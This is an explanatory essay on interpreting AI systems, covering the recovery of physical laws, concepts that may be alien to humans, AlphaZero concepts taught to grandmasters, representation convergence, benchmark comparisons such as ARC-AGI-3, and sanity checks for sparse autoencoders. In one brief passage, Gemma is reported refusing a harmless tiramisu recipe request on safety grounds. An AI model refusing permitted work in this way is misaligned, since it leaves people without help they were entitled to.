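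### How to check a claim of discovery

In some cases, no network could find the law, because the data don't determine it. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare two possible forces that pull an object towards a centre. At distance r, one produces an acceleration of 1/r², like gravity, and the other an acceleration of r, like a spring. Both accelerations are 1 when r is 1, so an object that circles at this distance with a speed of 1 moves identically under either force, and even an endless, perfect recording of its motion would fit both laws.

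A different experiment can distinguish the two laws. If somebody releases the object from rest at a distance of 2, its acceleration is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. After 0.4 units of time, the two predicted distances differ by about 0.14. If the measurements have a typical error of 0.1, a single measurement will be closer to the wrong law's prediction about 25% of the time, but the average of 16 repetitions will be closer to it only about 0.3% of the time. Yuan and Liu prove that, under fairly general conditions, researchers can recover a law as precisely as they like if and only if, for each pair of different candidates, some available experiment can distinguish them.

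Readers can ask similar questions when somebody announces that an AI has revealed how something works, for example that gene 1 controls the response to a drug.

1. **What exactly is the claim?** It could mean that the model relies on gene 1, that gene 1 helps to predict the response, or that changing gene 1 would change the response. Only the last would justify a treatment that targets the gene.
2. **What did the researchers leave out?** If they never measured gene 2, gene 1 may be getting credit for its effects.
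3. **Do other models agree?** Researchers should report whether equally accurate models also rely on gene 1, including models trained on other features.
4. **What did the researchers build in?** If they allowed the model to consider only ten genes, the discovery is at most that gene 1 matters more than the other nine.
5. **Does the method pass a check with a known answer?** It should find the right gene in simulated data. It should also find nothing when someone shuffles the responses among the tumours.
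6. **Has anyone tested the claim under new conditions?** More tumours of the same kind may not help, just as more recordings of a circular orbit would not. An experiment that blocks gene 1 without affecting gene 2 could prove the claim wrong.

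## Whether people can grasp the concepts AI systems use

Physicists already had the concepts of force and ellipse, so researchers could look for both inside networks that predict orbits. A network might also rely on something people have no concept for, and nobody would think to build a probe for it. Even a faithful explanation of such a network would mean little to people until they had learned the missing concept, if they could learn it at all.

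Ayonrinde and Jaburi use sets to describe the problem. C_M contains the concepts a machine uses, and C_H contains those its human interpreter has. If every concept in C_M is also in C_H, the interpreter can understand all of the machine's concepts straight away. If not, the interpreter has new concepts to learn. Some of the unfamiliar concepts may be "alien concepts" (C_A), which affect what the machine does but which no human could ever understand.

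### Explanatory optimism

Mechanistic interpretability can't get far if a network relies mostly on alien concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore think the field depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the conjecture is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, it is that they can understand most of it. The conjecture allows people as much time as they need, along with notes, tools and concise explanations.

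Just as any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, perhaps minds above some threshold can understand whatever other such minds understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no argument for this conjecture. The comparison with computers doesn't provide one either, because a person with pencil and paper can carry out every step of a program without knowing what the program is for.

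To refute the strong form, somebody would have to find one concept that matters to a network's behaviour and show that no person could learn it. The weak form would fail only if such concepts accounted for most of the important behaviour, and checking that requires a way to measure "most". Either refutation would be hard to achieve, because when people fail to learn a concept, the teaching may be at fault. Nobody has defined an explanatory complexity class either, so a defender could always reply that the network in question belongs to a different one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask other researchers to make the conjecture precise, and for now it is closer to a working assumption than to a testable claim.

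People may fail to grasp a machine's concept because it has no name yet, because its explanation is too long to hold in mind, or because no human could learn it, which is the only case where the concept would be alien.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for what machines have learned, because familiar words can mislead. For example, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network whose activity matched the sentiment of sentences fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". That name encourages people to assume that the unit follows the human idea of sentiment. A label such as sentiment_M would remind them that it probably differs from that idea in ways nobody has worked out.

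One objection is that people can describe any concept with the words they have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that this may be possible, but point out that a long description is awkward to use and hard to combine with other words. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to invent words, but it shows only that a missing name is an inconvenience, which people can overcome. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also note that naming a concept doesn't mean we understand it.

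Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent it. Most of their experiments taught human concepts to a model, such as keeping to a requested length, but one tried to capture a concept from the model. They had Google's model Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word, good_M, on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma scored its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when they asked for "extremely good_M" answers, and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not good_M" ones. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good_M, it refused on safety grounds, and refusals were often the answers it scored lowest. People can learn something about Gemma's standards from this, although they can express it with the ordinary word "refusal".

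Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went on to ask a version of Gemma what its new words meant. They then put the model's description into a request in place of the new word and calculated

effect = (score with the description − ordinary score) ÷ (score of the training examples − ordinary score)

so 100% means that the description changed the answers as much as the training examples would suggest.

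| What the new word was for | New word | Model's long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, long descriptions in existing words worked almost as well as the new words. This is not very surprising, because the researchers picked concepts people already have. The test also measures how a description affects the model, so a description can do well without telling a person what the concept is. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", but a wrong answer can be complete and coherent.

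When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word for one-sentence answers, its list included "lack". They tried asking for "a lack answer", and the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4, although nobody had trained that model on the new word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. Still, anyone can learn in a few seconds that the word makes these models brief, even though people don't know why it does.

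### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A harder test is to try to teach people a concept taken from a machine that outperforms them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, using a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games.

AlphaZero chooses a move by using a neural network to guide a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others it had considered and rejected. They looked for a vector v, a direction in the network's internal activity, such that

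v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the network's activity t moves into the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ is its activity t moves into a rejected one. If the plan was to avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Among the vectors that satisfied these conditions, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to set most entries to zero and leave a compact concept.

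They then filtered the candidates for concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then tested that version on positions it had not seen. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from positions in AlphaZero's games than from positions in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. "New" here means unusual in human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, so a player could already know a "new" concept that seldom appears in recorded games.

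Four grandmasters took part. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world titles. Each tried about four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

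| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere, to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king enough that AlphaZero could give up its queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards.

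Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and it had too few players and puzzles to be much more. It also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the players may have learned only to expect counterintuitive moves, though Schut and colleagues think top players look for such moves anyway. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, because after studying they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another.

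It is also uncertain how new the concepts were. Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and giving up pieces for a long-term advantage, but they were surprised by where AlphaZero did these things. The researchers suggest that people rely on rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, while AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of pieces and more to space and activity. If so, the grandmasters mostly learned when to apply ideas they already had.

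The grandmasters learned from examples alone, with no explanation to read. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle in words, but admit that they may not have captured it and that it isn't obvious what its examples have in common. A grandmaster might therefore learn a machine's concept well enough to use it even though nobody, including the grandmaster, can say what it is.

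The results support explanatory optimism, but only a modest version of it, because the researchers selected concepts that another program could learn quickly. Many of the concepts they discarded were probably familiar or useful in only one position, but this filter would also have removed any that were very hard to teach.

### Too long to follow, or beyond learning?

One of the concepts a grandmaster didn't grasp involved gaining space on the board instead of winning back lost material. The player found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles, but not in a later one. The 2023 paper suggests that the concept may be inherently difficult or that the player needed more examples, but there were too few puzzles and too little study time to tell which.

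The length of a calculation is a more familiar obstacle. AlphaZero can choose a complicated position because it can calculate far ahead, while a person may sensibly prefer a safer move. Schut and colleagues note that nobody can transfer this computing capacity to a human player, though people may still learn the ideas it helps AlphaZero find. A person can check each line of the calculation afterwards and understand every step, but there are too many steps to work through during a game.

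Even a complete account of a system may not help people understand it. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say the map isn't enough to understand the worm in a meaningful way. It is hard to tell from this example whether neuroscientists lack a concept or only a good summary.

The best candidates for concepts that people can't learn are probably adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that mean nothing to people but drastically alter a model's output. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect that such inputs will persist and that people won't be able to reason about them. But engineers can calculate which change will produce a given error, so people can study these cases at least partly. People may lack a good description of what the model responds to, which would make this another problem of names or length.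 No experiment has shown that a concept is impossible for people to learn, and it's hard to see what such an experiment would look like.

### Do capable systems arrive at the same concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, gives a general reason to expect AI systems to use few concepts that are alien to people. It holds that the world itself makes some concepts useful to almost any learner. For example, the exact position of each molecule in a gas hardly affects anything far away, but the temperature does, so very different minds would have reason to keep track of temperature.

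In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea about neural networks, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from images and another from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to people. If brains share this representation, more capable models should match brain activity more closely.

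There is evidence that people can grasp at least some of the concepts AI systems use. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be read from the program's network, although nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. This is stronger evidence than finding human concepts in a language model, which learned from text that people wrote. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence between models, and even with the human brain, "already overwhelming", but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

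The strength of the evidence depends on how researchers measure similarity. A network represents each input as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Some measures compare the overall arrangement of the points in two networks. Others compare only each input's k nearest neighbours, by calculating how much the lists from the two networks overlap.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that size alone can make networks look similar. Suppose that two networks have nothing in common. With n inputs, the expected overlap between their lists of neighbours is

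k ÷ (n − 1)

which is about 1% for ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs, however large the networks are. But common measures of the overall arrangement have a chance level that rises with the number of units relative to the number of inputs, so wide networks get higher scores. Depth adds to the problem. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give them 144 chances to find a high score, and two with 48 layers give them 2,304.

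To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that, for instance, a picture no longer went with its own caption. They recalculated the scores many times and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The apparent convergence in overall arrangement largely disappeared. Similarity in which items were neighbours remained, even between vision and language models, but similarity in the distances between those neighbours did not. For example, two models might both place a photograph of a cat near other cats, but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, that networks converge only on which things are near which.

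Later work mostly refines this conclusion. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ranks the standards of similarity by strength and points out that the Platonic hypothesis claims agreement by a very strong standard, but its evidence is overlap between neighbours, one of the weaker standards. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the rival measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between local and global similarity is hard to interpret. The hypothesis has also had little testing on models that predict the effects of actions, according to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026).

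*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even strong similarity in structure would not guarantee shared concepts. Two networks might group the same photographs together, one because they show wolves and the other because they show snow. Networks can also master the same task using different concepts, as Liu and colleagues' networks did with forces and ellipses.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim doubt that convergence will continue. They argue that the gap between people and machines may have narrowed while machines were catching up, but will probably widen as machines surpass people. This is plausible for skills but less clear for concepts, because AlphaZero surpassed every human player and still learned many of the concepts that people use.

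### Proofs that nobody has to follow

Mathematics is the clearest case in which a result can be correct without anyone understanding it. If somebody writes a proof in a suitable formal language, a program can check whether every step follows from the rules. A proof that passes is correct even if an AI system wrote it and nobody has read it.

In September 2026, a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists objected to the way AI companies were using their subject, as Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026) argues that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, though it does not dispute that AI can now solve major problems. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight.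 Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the ideas, often for years, until a student could learn them from a textbook. Now that AI systems can produce solutions directly, a solved problem no longer shows that anybody understands more than before. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, had also described expanding human understanding as the primary goal of mathematics.

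Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the medallists' objections "will not age well". Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks what counts as understanding changes. The human proof classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large class of symmetries, already runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. A "village of mathematicians" may similarly have to interpret what an AI system produces.

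The comparison is fair up to a point. People wrote the classification, so somebody presumably understood each part of it at the time, while AI can produce a proof before anyone understands any of it. Mathematicians can still work through the proof later, but the medallists worry about whether they will. They think that AI-conceived ideas need willing mathematicians to develop them, and that many rushed results make this harder.

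A correct proof can also fail to explain for reasons other than length, as the brute-force proofs of a model's accuracy do. We can prove that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 by adding them one at a time, or by pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101. A proof checker would accept both proofs, but only the pairing shows why the total is 50 × 101.

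The middle claim is that nothing is an explanation unless someone could understand it. If this means that one person must be able to hold the whole explanation in mind, then the classification cannot explain anything, however well mathematicians understand its parts. If people may divide up the work, invent words and use computers, as explanatory optimists assume, then an explanation can be long or use concepts that have no name. Only an alien concept would disqualify it, and nobody has identified one. On this reading, the middle claim could be true without disqualifying any explanation that researchers have found.

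It would matter again if AI systems turned out to use alien concepts, because an accurate description that used those concepts would raise the same problem as the explanations ARC expects, which may be useful only to an algorithm. The way mathematicians talk about proofs counts against the middle claim in such cases. The medallists regard understanding as the purpose of a proof, yet a proof that nobody understands is still a proof. Similarly, people could want understanding from an explanation without understanding being part of what makes it an explanation.

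## What comparison with human performance does to claims about how AI works

People often infer a capacity from an AI system's test score, much as they used to infer insight from a solved problem in mathematics:

1. The system does as well as people on a test.
2. People pass the test by using some capacity, such as a grasp of grammar or the ability to plan.
3. So the system has this capacity, and the capacity explains its score.

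The premises are about behaviour and people, but the conclusion is about what happens inside the system. Critics often make the reverse inference. When a system fails a test that people pass, they conclude that it lacks the capacity people use to pass it.

### Passing a test in another way

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends a distinction that linguists and psychologists already use between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is how it behaves when tested. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define both terms without presupposing a human kind of knowledge. They define competence as a computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely the system's behaviour meets that standard. A student who cheats in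 an exam performs well without competence, while a competent student who panics may perform badly.

An AI system can pass a test without the capacity that people use to pass it. Suppose one program has memorised a large table of sums and another has learned a general method of adding. If every question on the test is in the table, both programs get the same score. Millière and Rathkopf deny that a program with only a table is competent at addition, because it can't answer questions that aren't in the table.

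The pattern of errors can also tell us something. Suppose that a person and a classifier each label 90% of a set of images correctly, by methods that have nothing in common. They will both be right on about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the images and both wrong on about 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they will succeed or fail together on 82%. Researchers can measure how far the real overlap exceeds this chance level:

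similarity of errors = (observed overlap − expected overlap) ÷ (1 − expected overlap)

An observed overlap of 91% gives a score of 0.5. A high score suggests a similar strategy, though it could also come from images so blurred that any method would fail on them.

A system that has a capacity may still exercise it in an unfamiliar way. Claude added 36 and 59 by combining an estimate with an exact last digit, so the method children learn at school doesn't explain its answer. But it would be a mistake to say that Claude can't really add because its method isn't the human one. Millière and Rathkopf call this mistake mechanistic chauvinism, and say that competence depends on how general and flexible a method is. The conclusion of the inference therefore needs separate evidence for two claims, that the system can do the task in a wide range of new cases and that it does it as people do.

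### Failing a test for another reason

Firestone takes examples of unfair tests from psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect unsupported objects to fall, and may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well. Chimpanzees raised around people don't learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, so the fairer test confirmed that chimpanzees and humans differ in language ability.

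Tests of language models can be unfair in similar ways. To find out whether a model has learned that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" isn't, researchers can ask it which is better, or compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Millière and Rathkopf report that Hu and Frank often got better results by comparing probabilities. Answering a question about grammar is an additional task, which a model can fail even if it keeps track of the grammar. Lakretz and colleagues found that people outperformed language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

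Sometimes the dispute is about how *people* pass the test. Lewis and Mitchell found that language models did worse at analogies between strings of letters with a shuffled alphabet, and inferred that the models lack a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which the models did badly without tools. People have to count too, but they have little difficulty, especially when they can look back at the alphabet. If Webb and colleagues are right, the puzzle tests both analogy and counting, and researchers could easily overlook the counting because people find it easy.

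A defender of AI could blame every failure on some obstacle of this kind, and then no test would count against a system. The defence becomes testable when someone names the obstacle and removes it, as Lampinen did by supplying examples and Nim's teachers did by replacing speech with signs.

Critics can also judge machines, like other creatures, against an inflated picture of human competence. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting a network to be nearly perfect at grammar while ignoring the mistakes that people make. The opposite bias is anthropomorphism, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as reading human traits into a model's output too easily. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that researchers have fallen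 into one bias by trying to avoid the other.

Firestone suggests three remedies: give machines human limits, give people machine limits, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Some image classifiers label patterns of visual noise as armadillos, which looks bizarre, but they have to pick from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "noise". In 2019 Zhou and Firestone limited people in a similar way, showing them such images with a choice of labels, and people picked the machine's label more often than chance would predict.

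### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to test how well AI systems cope with unfamiliar situations. It consists of simple games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve all the games, whereas the best AI models scored under 1% in March 2026. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%.

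That score came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. In the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in the adapted setup and 62.7% in the standard one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, while the adapted setup also preserves its internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

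The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, scored 7.8% in the standard setup because its reasoning was lost after each action. No leading model had got past the first level of one game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Someone who had seen only the official result might have concluded that the model couldn't work out the rules, when a large part of the problem was the loss of its reasoning between actions.

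ARC Prize defended the standard setup as the fair way to compare models from different companies, and now publishes both scores. Neither setup matches the conditions for human players, who could remember their reasoning but had no scratch pad.

The human side of the comparison also involves choices. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it. GPT-6 Astra did better than people by this measure, using fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. It did much worse by cost. The run cost $17,332, which would have paid people for roughly 1,000 attempts, bonuses included. ARC Prize reasonably counts actions because it wants to know how much experience a player needs, but "better than people" is true only by that measure.

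The scores don't show how the model plays. ARC Prize says that GPT-6 Astra turns games into "compact symbolic world models", based on the model's notes, which list objects, coordinates and rules in a shorthand that it invented, along with plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". These notes are better evidence of a mechanism than a score is, because in the standard setup the model has to rely on them later. But they don't show how the network arrived at a rule or how it gets from a note to a move. Researchers could learn more by changing a rule in the notes and checking whether the next moves change to match. The highest scores came from the adapted setup, where there is the least evidence of how the model achieved them because ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the model preserves.

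The leading models mostly play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's rules. ARC Prize had also expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game, which was a sensible guess about machines that succeed by trial and error. The models' efficiency is evidence against brute force as an explanation of their scores, but it doesn't show that they work out the rules as people do.

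### When people mark the reasons

Researchers sometimes use human judgments to grade explanations as well as answers. They ask people to mark the part of an image that matters for its label, then score a heat map by how well it matches that part.

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues tested whether the same parts of an image are useful to people and to a classifier. They showed pieces of photographs, each covering 5% of the picture, and hid the rest. They chose the pieces in four ways: by recording where people looked, by asking people to draw around the most relevant area, and by using two attribution methods, GradCAM and XRAI, to find what mattered to the classifier. The table gives the results for photographs of objects. The classifier's answer counted as correct if the right label was among its top five.

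| How the researchers chose the piece | People's errors | Classifier's successes |
|---|---|---|
| Where people looked | 4.0% | 35% |
| What people drew | 4.2% | 80% |
| GradCAM | 15.0% | 30% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 50% |

People did equally well with the two kinds of human-chosen piece, but the classifier did far better with the drawn ones. A score for matching "human attention" could therefore depend heavily on how researchers record attention. The drawn pieces also helped the classifier more than the pieces that attribution methods picked to explain its decisions. Those methods may have missed the areas it relied on. But a classifier trained on whole photographs may react strangely to a mostly black one, so its success with a drawn piece doesn't show that it relies on that area in the full picture.

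The comparison favoured people in one respect, because the experiment used only six categories while the classifier had to choose among 365. This may partly explain why the classifier never succeeded with indoor scenes, where people made few errors with most kinds of piece. The results for objects come from just 20 photographs, so 80% means 16 of them.

Müller and colleagues point out that a mismatch between a heat map and human attention has at least three possible causes. The classifier may use unsuitable parts of the image, the heat map may misrepresent the classifier, or people may be wrong about what matters. They describe a study by Zhang and colleagues in which people ranked pieces of a scene by relevance and put the main object first. Other people needed fewer pieces to recognise the scene when the pieces followed a network's ranking instead, because the network's top pieces included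 more of the background. The human rankings were therefore a poor guide to which pieces helped people recognise the scene.

Researchers do the same with text. In ERASER, a collection of language tasks that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, people marked the passages that justify each answer. Suppose a program labels film reviews as positive or negative, and has learned to call a review negative whenever it mentions a certain director. An accurate explanation would highlight the director's name and get no credit, because people would have marked words like "dreadful". A false explanation that highlighted "dreadful" would get full credit. DeYoung and colleagues therefore measured faithfulness separately, by deleting the highlighted passage and checking how much the program's confidence changed, as other researchers do with pixels. Deleting "dreadful" would leave this program's confidence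 unchanged.

The human markings can help us judge the program's reasons, but only once we have found out what those reasons are by other means, such as a test like this. If we already know that the program relies on the director's name, the markings show that it is relying on the wrong thing.

### Readable features in a network that has learned nothing

Internal features raise the same problem, because people judge them partly by whether they match familiar concepts. A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label, so researchers use a language model to write the labels. EleutherAI, a research group, found that these labels resemble human-written ones. To score a label, the researchers give it to a language model with passages in which some words are marked, and test whether the model can tell if the feature was active on those words. If it can,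 they count the feature as interpretable.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The random copies had learned nothing and couldn't predict text, yet their features often got interpretability scores similar to those of the trained models, particularly in the larger models. In another control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random code for each word every time the word appeared, and its features' scores fell to about chance.

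This control suggests that a network can score well by doing little more than representing the same word the same way each time. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few. In the trained networks, features in later layers were less tied to particular words, but the standard scores didn't reflect the difference.

Other researchers replied that the result is better evidence about the scores than about sparse autoencoders. The most useful explanation is in a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. "Active on this word" is the easiest kind of label to check, and one participant found that all the example features they looked at from the random networks were of this kind. Anthropic ran a similar control in 2023 on a one-layer network. It also found many features for single words, but its researchers couldn't make sense of most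 of the others. Heap and colleagues mostly agree with this reply. They say that sparse autoencoders may capture more in trained models than in random ones, but that a high average score doesn't prove they do.

Most of these labels were presumably true. If a feature of a random network is active only on the word "nature", then "active on 'nature'" describes it correctly. But it is a mistake to infer from such a label that training gave the network a concept of nature.

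A later experiment is more worrying because it used a wider range of tests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact but fixed some parts of the autoencoder at or near random values.

| Test | Fully trained autoencoder | With restricted random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
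| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They also made artificial data from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of this test, three of the four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the features. The fourth found 43%.

The restricted autoencoders were only partly random, since the rest of each one still learned. In one version, even the restricted directions could move until their cosine similarity with their starting point fell to 0.8. At that limit, a direction of length 1 has a component of 0.6 perpendicular to where it started, so the restricted directions may have learned more than "random" suggests. The artificial data don't have this weakness, and they clearly show that an autoencoder can reconstruct activity well without finding the features that produced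 it.

Better measures may solve part of the problem. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared features with concepts that people had annotated in advance, and some of its measures clearly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. The human annotations helped because features had to match particular concepts, not just have a readable label. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used a different method to find features. It found none of 175 concepts in two language models with random weights and 11 in a third, so not all methods find many concepts in untrained models.

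### Do more accurate models become less like people?

Human answer keys would be a reasonable shortcut for judging explanations if the best models solved tasks as people do. To test whether image classifiers do, Fel, Linsley and colleagues compared 84 of them in 2022 with data on which parts of an image people rely on. They found a trade-off, with the most accurate classifiers becoming less like people in which parts of an image they relied on and how they used them.

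Later work by the same group supports the same conclusion. In 2023 Linsley and colleagues reported that as networks became more accurate, they had stopped getting better at predicting the activity of neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that helps them recognise objects. In 2025 they found that networks' similarity to primate vision had levelled off, and in some cases fallen, as the networks reached or exceeded human accuracy.

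Some models have become more human-like by other measures. When a photograph combines the shape of a cat with the texture of an elephant's skin, people nearly always say "cat", while older networks often classify it as an elephant. In 2023 Dehghani and colleagues at Google tested a vision model with 22 billion weights on images of this kind. It classified them by shape 87% of the time, compared with about 96% for people, which was much closer than earlier networks had come. So a model can respond to more human-like features even as the regions of the image it uses become less human-like. The evidence about those regions, however, comes from attribution methods, which may misrepresent the model.

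The trade-off between accuracy and similarity to people isn't inevitable either. Fel and colleagues trained networks to rely on the same parts of an image as people do, and the networks became both more accurate and more human-like. Accuracy alone doesn't seem to determine which strategy a network uses, and ordinary training doesn't seem to favour the human one. A heat map that looks sensible to people is therefore weak evidence that it correctly describes an accurate model.

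### When the answer key is wrong

A human answer key is also a limited standard when the system is more accurate than the people who wrote it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from researchers in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working without human hints, got 49 right. Several of those 49 answers at first seemed wrong, but when the experts checked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions.

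Older tests contain many more errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 98 physics questions from a well-known AI exam on which the model's answers had been marked wrong. It attributed 86 of these rejections to faults in the exam, 4 to the automatic grader and 8 to the model. Leaving out the faulty questions raised the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol from 47% to 79%. Checking only rejected answers can miss cases where the model and the answer key make the same mistake, so corrections of this kind tend to favour the model. But 86 out of 98 is too many to dismiss, and anyone who had used the original score to argue that the model couldn't do graduate physics would have been wrong.

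The experts corrected their solutions because they were trying to get the physics right, and agreement with them was only a convenient check. People who mark the reasons for a program's decision can be wrong too, like the bank staff who believed in the postcode penalty, but their mistakes are harder to find. Physicists can redo a calculation, but when a heat map differs from human markings, researchers have to test the network further to find out which is wrong.

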